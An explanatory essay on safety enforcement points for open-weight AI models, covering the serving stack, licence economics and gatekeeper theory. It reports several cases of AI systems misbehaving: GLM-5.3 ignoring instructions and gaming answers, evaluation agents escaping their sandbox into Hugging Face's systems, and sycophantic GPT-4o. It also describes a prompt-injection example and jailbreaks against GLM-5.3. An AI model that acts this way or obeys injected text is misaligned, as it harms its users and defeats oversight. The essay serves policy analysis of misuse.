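# Where safety controls can sit when AI model weights are free to download

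## What does a user still need once a model's weights are free?

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what text the model produces in response to any input. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Some developers keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the licence restricts some uses. Two of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 are GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, made by the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI respectively.

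A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, because it has no way to reach the copies. This makes it harder to enforce safety rules on these models, such as a rule against using them to break into other people's computers. However, weights do nothing by themselves. Using them requires other software, a lot of hardware and usually a few accounts with other companies. Each of these is a candidate enforcement point, a place where someone other than the user can check, refuse, record or stop a use of the model.

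### One request, layer by layer

A programmer at a small online shop might open a coding agent and tell it to find and fix a checkout bug that sometimes charges customers twice.

The user's instruction goes first to the agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The harness adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the serving software. The serving software (vLLM is a widely used free example) loads the weights into memory, splits the text into word fragments called tokens, runs them through the weights and returns the answer one token at a time. The serving software needs computing power, which for a large model means a cluster of specialised chips.

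The model produces only text, so it relies on the harness to open files and run programs. It outputs a request in an agreed format, say to search the shop's code for the payment function, and the harness runs the search and sends back the results. The programs that the harness can run this way, such as a file search, an editor, a command line or a browser, are called tools. This cycle may repeat dozens of times as the agent reads the function, runs the tests, edits a line and runs the tests again. Towards the end, the agent also uses outside services, downloading a newer payments library from a public registry and uploading the fix to the site that hosts the shop's code.

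The weights do not change between rounds of this loop, so the harness usually sends the accumulated conversation each time, including the code and test results. Whoever runs the serving software can therefore read nearly the whole job, not just the programmer's typed request, which matters a good deal for enforcement. With a closed model, the developer normally runs that software. With open weights, it may be run by a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, or by a user who is self-hosting, which means running downloaded weights on computers they own or rent.

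| Layer | Who can see or stop the request: closed model | Open weights, through a host | Open weights, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, which can alter or retire the model | The host, which picks the version it runs | The user |
| Serving software | The developer, which can read and refuse requests | The host, which can read and refuse requests | The user |
| Computing power | The developer and its cloud supplier | The host and its cloud supplier | A rental company, which sees a customer and a bill; nobody else if the user owns the machines |
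| Harness | Whoever runs the harness | The same | The same |
| Tools | Whoever administers the machine on which they act | The same | The same |
| Outside services | The service, which sees an account and can refuse it | The same | The same |

Releasing the weights changes only the upper half of this table. The site that stores the shop's code still receives the same login and upload, whichever model wrote the fix.

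The weights and good serving software are free, but a user still has to pay for computing power. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, of which 40 billion are used to produce any one token. The rest must stay available because the next token may need them. At one byte each, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Z.ai's own hosted service launched at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. If the checkout bug took two million input tokens and fifty thousand output tokens, the bill would be about three dollars. Saving three dollars doesn't justify assembling a cluster of chips, so people who self-host a model of this size have some other reason, such as very heavy use, confidential data or a wish not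 to be watched.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who can afford the hardware and have the expertise. They add that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people without that skill to download. Those people don't need the skill, but they still need the hardware, or a host willing to run the model for them, because the altered copy is as large as the original.

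### What the developer gives up

A developer that serves its own model can monitor for abuse, ask customers who they are, limit how much each account uses, patch the model quickly and, as a last resort, take it down. Once the weights are released, the developer can do none of this for downloaded copies.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known repository for downloading model weights. If the same fault had appeared in that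 model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but, as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix to an open model works only where the people running it choose to install it.

Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, even though existing copies continue to circulate. This is plausible for a 750-gigabyte model, which is hard for most users to store and run themselves.

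People tend to overlook that developers lose rate limits when weights are free to download, since someone running the model on their own machines is limited only by the hardware. Rate limits let a developer slow someone down without first deciding that they are doing anything wrong, which is useful when a thousand automated attempts at an attack each look like ordinary programming.

That leaves the safeguards the developer shipped with the model, but Casper and colleagues explain that whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off the safeguards around it and remove the ones that training put into the weights. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. A company does the screening and monitoring on its own servers, and a downloader need not run either,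 so the trained refusals are the only protection sure to come with the download. In the risk framework that Z.ai staff wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tse and colleagues likewise describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release.

### How capable the free models are

This matters mainly because free models are now capable enough to do harm. The best evidence that they can comes from computer security, where testers can measure success fairly clearly.

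ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerability and must build an attack that exploits it. The attack can partly succeed, for instance by crashing the program, or fully succeed by achieving arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

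The main source on Kimi K3 is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test in July by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards off, averaged 20. Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even the one success is weak evidence of how Kimi K3 would do against a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting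 any of this.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and was worried enough by the result to withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with it under controlled conditions. Z.ai then published the weights.

On 29 September Anthropic, which sells closed models, released its own analysis. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the counts. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release that spring as too dangerous, did so in 56. On a second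 set of 100 tasks, built from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target program 4 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 6 per cent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, 0 per cent.

Z.ai's own ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.3 is 54.4 per cent, which includes credit for partial progress, whereas the 12 per cent figure counts only finished attacks. Partial credit is also how Kimi K3 could score 32 per cent without finishing an attack. The rise in finished attacks from Kimi K3's zero to GLM-5.3's 12 per cent is real, but its size is approximate because two different teams ran the tests with different set-ups.

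A 12 per cent success rate matters because an attacker needs only one success and can try again. If every attempt had the same independent 12 per cent chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success nearly three times in four. The true figure is surely lower, because successes will cluster on the easier bugs, but retrying still improves the attacker's odds, especially for someone who self-hosts and has no rate limit. The model also doesn't need to be given a known bug. One Anthropic researcher ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. According to Vonk, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files off a visitor's computer.

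Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never got past those of Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but others support its findings on GLM-5.3's capability. CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In July 2026 UK AISI put the best open model 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

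### Three problems that need different controls

People who call for safety controls on open models may be worried about any of three problems, and the user has a different role in each.

In one of them the user intends harm. Criminals have for some time sold one another stolen access keys, ways around safeguards and purpose-built malicious models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a threat analyst who said that criminals can now download GLM-5.2 and make their own versions of such products. Another expert in the article thought that few of them yet had the skill to use AI on a massive scale, and that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was poor. Both assessments date from June, before GLM-5.3. Whatever their skill, these users will switch off any control they can reach, so only a control that someone else operates has a chance of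 stopping them.

Users also need protection from an agent's mistakes. A programmer at the shop might ask an agent to fix one bug, and the agent might delete the table of past orders while tidying up. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's separate tests, alongside its successful attacks. Closed models can misbehave too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions OpenAI evaluation agents that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Open weights add another source of error, because customising a model can weaken its safety training even when the data is innocent, as Tse and colleagues note. A harness that asks for confirmation before deleting anything would not stop a criminal, who would turn that check off, but the shop has every reason to leave it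 on.

The remaining case is an outsider who manipulates someone else's agent. Suppose the documentation of that payments library contains a hidden line instructing any agent that reads it to send the customer list to a certain address. The model receives this line as text, just as it received the programmer's instruction, and may act on it. This is called prompt injection. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found from developers' own figures that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. The shop would welcome protection here too, but it may not know it needs any, because the attack arrives in a file its own agent fetched.

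A host that monitors its traffic cannot always tell these cases apart. In each case, it may see a model preparing to copy a customer list to an unfamiliar address, but the text doesn't show whether the host's customer is a thief, a victim, or someone whose agent has gone wrong.

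## Why do companies give weights away, and what do they sell instead?

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights gives the result to its competitors. Companies that publish them anyway mostly expect to earn money from something people buy alongside the model. Economists call such a product a complement, meaning that people want more of it when the other product becomes cheaper.

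The programmer Joel Spolsky popularised the idea in the software business with his essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002). When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need a hotel room, so hotels can charge more, and their owners would like flights to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky called the lowest price that can last the commodity price, which arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods. He advised companies to push their complements towards that price, and thought this explained why profit-seeking companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM, for instance, was turning into a consulting business, and cheap business software meant more work for consultants.

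A company can overdo this. Sun Microsystems sold computers, so it had good reason to fund free software. But Sun also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any make of computer and so gave customers less reason to buy Sun's. Spolsky pointed out that a company without an advantage in either hardware or software has to accept the commodity price for both.

In 1986, the economist David Teece published a paper asking why inventors so often lose out to companies that invented nothing. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, gives the example of the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and brought to the United States in 1973. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was poorly placed to provide. General Electric and Technicare already had the service staff and the reputation, and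 they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI lost the lead within six years. Its failing scanner business forced it to sell itself in the same year that its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, distributors and repair shops. If copying is easy and one company controls a specialised asset that everyone needs, that company could conceivably take all the profit. Owners of general-purpose assets have less power, because the inventor can go to someone else.

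Published weights are about as easy to copy as an invention can be, while the computers needed to run the largest models are scarce and expensive. On Teece's account, most of the profit should go to whoever has the computers, unless the developer finds a way to keep it.

### A pricing example

Suppose people buy weights and hosting together and care only about the combined price. If the weights cost *w* and the hosting costs *h*, then 100 − *w* − *h* people buy. For simplicity, suppose also that running the model costs nothing.

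A developer charges 40 per customer for the weights, and a single separate company charges *h* for hosting. The number of customers is 100 minus the combined price, so the host earns *h* × (60 − *h*). It earns the most by charging 30, which gets it 30 customers and 900, while the developer earns 40 × 30 = 1,200. If the weights become free, the host earns *h* × (100 − *h*), so it raises its price to 50, gets 50 customers and earns 2,500. Customers also benefit because the combined price falls from 70 to 50.

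The host gains 1,600 and the developer loses 1,200, so the developer would only give the weights away if it owned the host. A company that owned both would earn 2,500 instead of 2,100. However, it could also earn 2,500 by charging 40 for the weights and 10 for the hosting, since customers only care about the total price. The example explains why a host wants weights to be cheap, but not why a developer would let everyone download its own weights.

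Downloads also let rivals host the model. If a second host offers the same model for 49, it takes every customer. The first host cuts its price to 48, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches zero and nobody earns anything from the hundred customers using the model. With realistic costs, the price would stop at the cost of running the model, which still leaves nothing to pay for training. A lab that gives away its weights and sells only hosting is in much the same position as Sun.

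The developer could still earn money by charging rival hosts a fee. If each host had to pay it 50 per customer, competition would push the price down to 50 and no further. Fifty customers would buy, and the developer would collect 2,500 without running any computers itself. It would need a way to make the hosts pay, and in 2026 several Chinese labs began writing such a requirement into their licences.

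### What the companies sell

An open-core business gives away a central product and charges for add-ons or related services. Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud-computing company, does this with its Qwen models. According to the Qwen team, the downloadable version of its largest model, Qwen3.8, accepts only text. The paid version, Qwen3.8-Max, runs on Alibaba's computers. It also accepts images, can take in more text by default, and has built-in tools.

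Until August 2026 Alibaba held back more than that, selling access to its Max models, the top of the range, without publishing their weights. The newsletter AI Central reported in April that Alibaba would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing once they have a real product to run.

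Alibaba is well placed to profit from this. *China's AI firms scaled up on open source models*, a South China Morning Post article, applies Spolsky's argument to the company and cites an estimate that it has about 36 per cent of China's cloud market. Cloud revenue has been Alibaba's biggest source of growth since 2024, the year after it began releasing Qwen. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because demand for AI computing was rising everywhere.

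Alibaba's Qwen models are widely distributed. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than three billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 models that others had derived from Qwen. Downloads may overstate the number of users, since a company's servers may fetch the same files many times. Most of the downloads are also of models much smaller than the largest one, for which Hugging Face counted only 978 downloads in one month. People who want to use the largest model will generally pay a host to run it.

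Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells a complement to every model. Before Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia and its competitor AMD worked with Moonshot and the makers of the serving software so that the model would run on Nvidia and AMD chips from the first day (vLLM, 2026). Nvidia also published free software for running and retraining Qwen3.8. Closed models also need chips, but their developers are a few very large buyers, some of which design their own. Free models bring in many smaller buyers who can't design their own chips.

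Moonshot has no big cloud or chip business to support, so it has different reasons for releasing weights. According to the blog Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Programmers abroad then noticed that they were good and cheap. Open weights also suited customers who would not send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot also needed other hosts because it did not have enough computers to meet demand. The shortage was severe enough that it paused new sign-ups after launching K3.

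Labs also sell coding subscriptions, which cover a coding agent and a certain amount of use for a monthly fee. The harness helps sell the model. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks weights matter less and less compared with the harness. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 episode of his podcast Interconnects, he said that even a huge and excellent free model would hardly matter to people who didn't understand the harness and tools needed to make it work like Anthropic's Claude. The programmer at the online shop bought a tool that fixes bugs and may never have asked which model it uses.

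### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its earlier K2 model came with the MIT licence, a short, very permissive free-software licence, plus one paragraph about displaying the model's name. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's licence goes further and that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" instead of open source.

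Moonshot AI's licence for the *Kimi-K3* weights lets anyone, free of charge, use, copy, modify and sell the model, subject to five clauses.

**Clause 1** requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

**Clause 2** covers what the licence calls Model as a Service, which means giving outsiders access to inference or fine-tuning (further training on one's own data) with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The obvious case is a host whose customers can send any text they like. The definition excludes companies that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts, and end-user products in which the model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". A shop's returns assistant is clearly exempt. A coding agent that follows any instruction its user types is harder to classify because the user controls much of the input, but the mention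 of harnesses suggests that Moonshot meant to exempt it.

If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a service, and together they take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". The $20 million includes all their revenue, even if it is unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud company that resells models is already above it. The requirement also applies to more than hosting. Amazon, which sells access to many models, would need Moonshot's agreement to put K3 into a shopping assistant, while an equally large retailer without a hosting business would not.

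**Clause 3** requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the name "Kimi K3" prominently to its users.

Clause 4 exempts two kinds of use from the agreement and the display rule. The first is internal use, meaning use that gives no outsider access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. The second is use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A company with a very large product can therefore avoid the display rule by buying from a certified host. This gives hosts a reason to want certification, and Moonshot decides who gets it.

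**Clause 5** disclaims any warranty or liability.

The licence also covers modified versions, so a large host can't avoid it by retraining the model. But its terms are commercial, and apart from requiring users to obey the law, it doesn't limit what they may do with K3. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, by contrast, includes a clause on security review. Moonshot now has contracts with companies that host its model, and it could add safety conditions to them. It can't do this with people who host the model themselves, because they never have to contact Moonshot.

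The contracts also give governments a transaction they can restrict. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would let the government stop people from using weights they had downloaded, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. But a host that signs a contract with Moonshot and sends it money is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, which the American government has several ways to forbid.

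### Who has agreed to pay

The licence does not name a price. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking for up to 30 per cent of revenue (*Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, carried by Deccan Chronicle). At Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that would be up to 90 cents and $4.50 respectively.

A later Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, described early talks between Moonshot and the three largest American cloud companies. They had not settled how to split the revenue, who would have access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Auditing matters because Moonshot doesn't otherwise know how much a host has sold. No agreement with any of the three had become public by early December 2026. The talks were also complicated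 because the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

Smaller companies were quicker to sign. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot in July without giving the percentage. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, told Reuters that it too had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Together AI (2026) announced on 29 July that it would offer every future open Moonshot model from the day of release. Its customers can remove the Kimi name from their products.

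These hosts get some help in return. In *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3*, Baseten thanks Moonshot for access to the weights before release, and DigitalOcean's chief executive said hosts pay partly for help running a model well and for an early look at the next one. A host that broke the terms would still have its copy of K3, but it might not get the next model before its release.

Microsoft's customers can already use K3, though Microsoft and Moonshot have no public deal. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that another host, Fireworks AI, began offering it on Microsoft's Foundry platform on 30 July. Microsoft's Foundry listing, *FW-Kimi-K3*, labels the service a non-Microsoft product and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems. This arrangement looks like the relaying that clause 2 exempts.

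Rival hosts have so far barely undercut Moonshot, although the pricing example predicts that they would keep doing so until the profit was gone. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. In November DeepInfra was advertising a price only about 5 per cent lower. The revenue share may be setting a minimum price, as the 50 did in the example. But K3 is also very expensive to run. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* gives Moonshot's recommended minimum as a cluster of 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and a host with more demand than its chips can serve has no reason to cut its price. We cannot tell from list prices alone which explanation is right.

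### How the other licences compare

Alibaba adopted similar terms within weeks. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) explains that a smaller Qwen3.8 model comes with the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use. The largest model has its own licence, with a higher revenue threshold than Moonshot's. This licence covers companies that sell an "AI work assistant" as well as those that sell hosted access. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the extra category as coding assistants. Alibaba has its own coding tool, Qoder, so it has a reason to charge other harness makers that Moonshot's licence exempts.

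The Chinese lab MiniMax sets conditions for every commercial user of its M3 model, whether or not they sell hosted access. A business whose products built on M3 earn more than $20 million a year needs written permission. Other businesses can use M3 for free without asking permission if they display the model's name and email MiniMax a one-time notice. MiniMax also bans some uses, including any military purpose and disinformation meant to cause harm. For some of its models, companies can buy permission through a reseller, at a fixed monthly price or by volume, according to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*. Such terms have had some effect on hosts. BestHub, an industry site, reports that Ollama offered MiniMax's earlier M2.7 as a cloud service only after obtaining a commercial licence.

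Meta and Google limit what they give away in two other ways. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires a separate deal only from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, which in practice means a handful of Meta's rivals. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* notes that Meta then released no weights for its newer Muse Spark models. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models, the fourth generation under Apache 2.0, but keeps its much stronger Gemini models on its own servers.

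| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Who must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell hosted access, if total revenue exceeds $20 million a year | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| Qwen3.8, largest version | Companies that sell hosted access or AI work assistants, if total revenue exceeds $50 million a year | The same as for Kimi K3 |
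| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose products built on it earn over $20 million a year | All commercial users |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release | Anyone who distributes it or a product that contains it |
| Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 | Nobody | Nobody |

Alderson sees a general trend towards tighter licences, with the exception of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose licences became more permissive. DeepSeek makes it harder for the other labs to charge, because a host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer a DeepSeek model instead, although the host's customers may not want to switch.

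### Is the model too expensive to give away?

Lambert doubts that companies can keep funding free models for much longer by selling complementary products. People tell Meta to commoditise its complements, he said, but nobody has ever done that with something that costs a trillion dollars to make. He gave Apple as an example of a company that could afford to spend hundreds of billions on AI and has chosen not to.

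In the pricing example, free weights were worth 1,600 to the only host. That host would pay to train the model and give it away if training cost 1,000, but not if it cost 2,000. If four hosts shared the gain equally, none would pay 1,000 alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Lambert has considered a consortium in which many companies each contribute a few million dollars, but he expects it would take years to get going.

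A trillion dollars is far more than any lab has spent on a single model. Lambert guessed that the leading American labs spend about ten times as much as the Chinese ones, and was puzzled that the American models were only a little better. A lab that follows the leaders can save money by learning from them, sometimes directly. American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denies. The two biggest free models of the year, K3 and Qwen3.8, both came out after Lambert made his objection, so the cost has not yet stopped anyone determined to publish.

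The revenue figures are more favourable to Lambert. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that Moonshot's sales were running at just over $100 million a year in early March. Two months later the company raised more than $2 billion from investors, about 20 times that amount, so for now investors are paying for the free models. To bring in another $100 million a year from a 30 per cent share of other hosts' K3 sales, Moonshot would need those sales to reach about $333 million a year. One observer quoted in FT Chinese's *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* called income from the models themselves "small and low margin for now" even at Alibaba, which has a cloud business that can benefit from them.

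Moonshot and Alibaba now want a share of what other companies earn from their weights. Under Spolsky's strategy, they would instead make the model as cheap as possible and profit from something else. That strategy still works for Nvidia, which sells chips whichever model wins and leaves the cost of training K3 and Qwen to the labs. If training keeps getting more expensive, more labs will probably want a contract with every host large enough to be worth charging.

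## When can a product or service used with a free model enforce safety rules?

A law or a contract with Moonshot could require a host to screen its customers for misuse. This requirement would achieve little if the customers it was meant to stop could easily use something else.

Legal scholars have studied this kind of arrangement since the 1980s. The American law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of an offence but could have prevented it. One of his examples was the accountant whose client commits fraud. He called such people gatekeepers if they can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for making gatekeepers enforce a rule:

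1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the people who commit it.
2. Private companies have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A host's customers might use a model to break into computers. Penalties often fail to deter hackers, who may be anonymous and live abroad. The host has only a weak motive to step in. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, but a host that charges by the token earns as much from a hacker's use as from anyone else's. Detection is fairly easy because the text already passes through the host's machines. But a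 free model makes enforcement unusually difficult because it gives the wrongdoer alternatives to the host.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles, which Zittrain calls whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A repository can act as a bouncer when someone asks for the weights, but it can't see what happens after the download. A host can act as a chaperone because it sees every round of an agent's work.

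### Why the alternatives matter so much

Kraakman (1998) later wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a summary of the field, that when misconduct is intentional, gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers".

Auditors are hard to avoid because other people insist on them. A company that wants investors' money can't audit itself, because it needs a signature that investors trust. An exploit works without anyone's approval, so a criminal who uses a model to write one never has to show which host ran the model and can use any route that produces the exploit.

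If the developer of a closed model turns a user away, the user has to settle for a different model, which may be worse, but a user of an open-weight model can get the same model from another host or run it themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they are running, cites the objection that open-weight models can run in too many places for a few large cloud companies to serve as a chokepoint.

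The objection matters much less when the risk is an agent's own mistakes or manipulation by outsiders. The online shop wants protection from both, so it has no reason to look for a host or harness that doesn't provide it.

### When does a user leave?

A user will leave the controlled route if the alternative gives them more after all costs:

value − price − burden < alternative's value − alternative's price − switching cost

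The burden is everything the user has to put up with because of the control, such as identity checks, delays, wrongly refused requests and loss of privacy. For someone who intends harm, it also includes the harmful work the control blocks and the risk of getting caught. The switching cost is the time, money and skill needed to move off the product or service, spread over the months the user expects to benefit from moving.

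The table works this out for four users. All the figures are invented, in dollars a month.

| | Online shop | Hobbyist | Large criminal group | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value without any control | 5,000 | 60 | 50,000 | 12,000 |
| Price | 300 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Burden | 100 | 15 | 45,000 | 10,800 |
| **Left over if they stay** | **4,600** | **25** | **4,000** | **200** |
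| Alternative's value | 4,700 | 45 | 50,000 | 12,000 |
| Alternative's price | 280 | 5 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Switching cost | 500 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Left over if they leave** | **3,920** | **30** | **25,000** | **−13,000** |

The shop could move to a slightly cheaper host, but it trusts that host less with its customers' data. It stays with its current host and would accept a burden of up to $780 before leaving, so the current host could be much stricter without losing the shop.

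A hobbyist who poses no danger to anyone writes crime fiction, and the host keeps refusing harmless scenes. A smaller free model that runs on a gaming computer is worse but doesn't refuse, so the hobbyist leaves the host. They would have stayed if the burden of the refusals had been $9 instead of $15.

The large criminal group can rent machines and run the same weights itself. The host's checks block nine-tenths of what the group wants to do, so the group leaves, and stricter checks would give it more reason to leave. The group would stay with the host only if running the weights itself cost at least $21,000 a month more than it does now, and the host has no way to raise that cost.

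The small group faces the same checks and has the same alternative, but its crimes don't bring in enough to pay for a cluster of chips. It stays with the host and does the little that the host fails to catch. This agrees with Tse and colleagues' view that the danger from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But the small group's position could change quickly. If a more skilled gang rented out unrestricted access for $3,000 a month with no setup effort, the small group would have $9,000 left over and would leave the host too.

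Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes for describing such people: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. These fit the inequality quite well. Skill, organisation and existing infrastructure lower the cost of switching, money pays for the alternative, and a group that plans to operate for two years can spread the cost over a longer period than one that needs results within a week.

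Because the weights are free, it is easy to underestimate the cost of running a model oneself. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which studies the economics of finding software flaws with AI, notes that open weights replace the model company's bill with the cost of computing power, engineering, maintenance and checking the results. A cheaper model can raise the total cost if it reports many nonexistent flaws that someone has to sort through. The paper recommends comparing the cost of the whole process at a fixed level of quality. A criminal group has to make the same comparison and may find that using free weights is expensive.

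Developers can also make misuse harder by training models, before release, so that their safeguards are difficult to remove. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so these techniques can at best make removal laborious enough to deter people. In the inequality, the techniques add to the switching cost, but only until somebody publishes a copy with the safeguards removed.

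### How much harm does a control prevent?

A user who meets a control and leaves may carry on elsewhere, as the large group does. The share of blocked harmful use that continues by another route is called displacement. With it, we can estimate the effect of a control:

harm prevented = share of harmful use that passes the enforcement point × share of that use detected × (1 − displacement)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 per cent of harmful use passes through hosts that check for it, those hosts block 80 per cent of it, and 60 per cent of the blocked use continues elsewhere. The control then prevents 0.40 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.128, or 12.8 per cent of harmful use.

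This could be true even if 95 per cent of all use passes through those hosts. Imagine 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. The hosts run 9,500 of the jobs but only 40 of the harmful ones, because harmful users have the most reason to avoid them. The other 60 are among the 500 jobs that run elsewhere. A company's share of a model's traffic is therefore a very poor measure of how much harm the company could prevent.

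Better detection wouldn't help much. If the hosts caught every harmful job they ran, they would prevent 16 per cent of the harm instead of 12.8 per cent. They would prevent 32 per cent if all the harmful jobs passed through them, or if nobody they blocked went elsewhere. The quality of the alternatives matters most because it affects both how many harmful users come to the controlled hosts and how many go elsewhere after being blocked.

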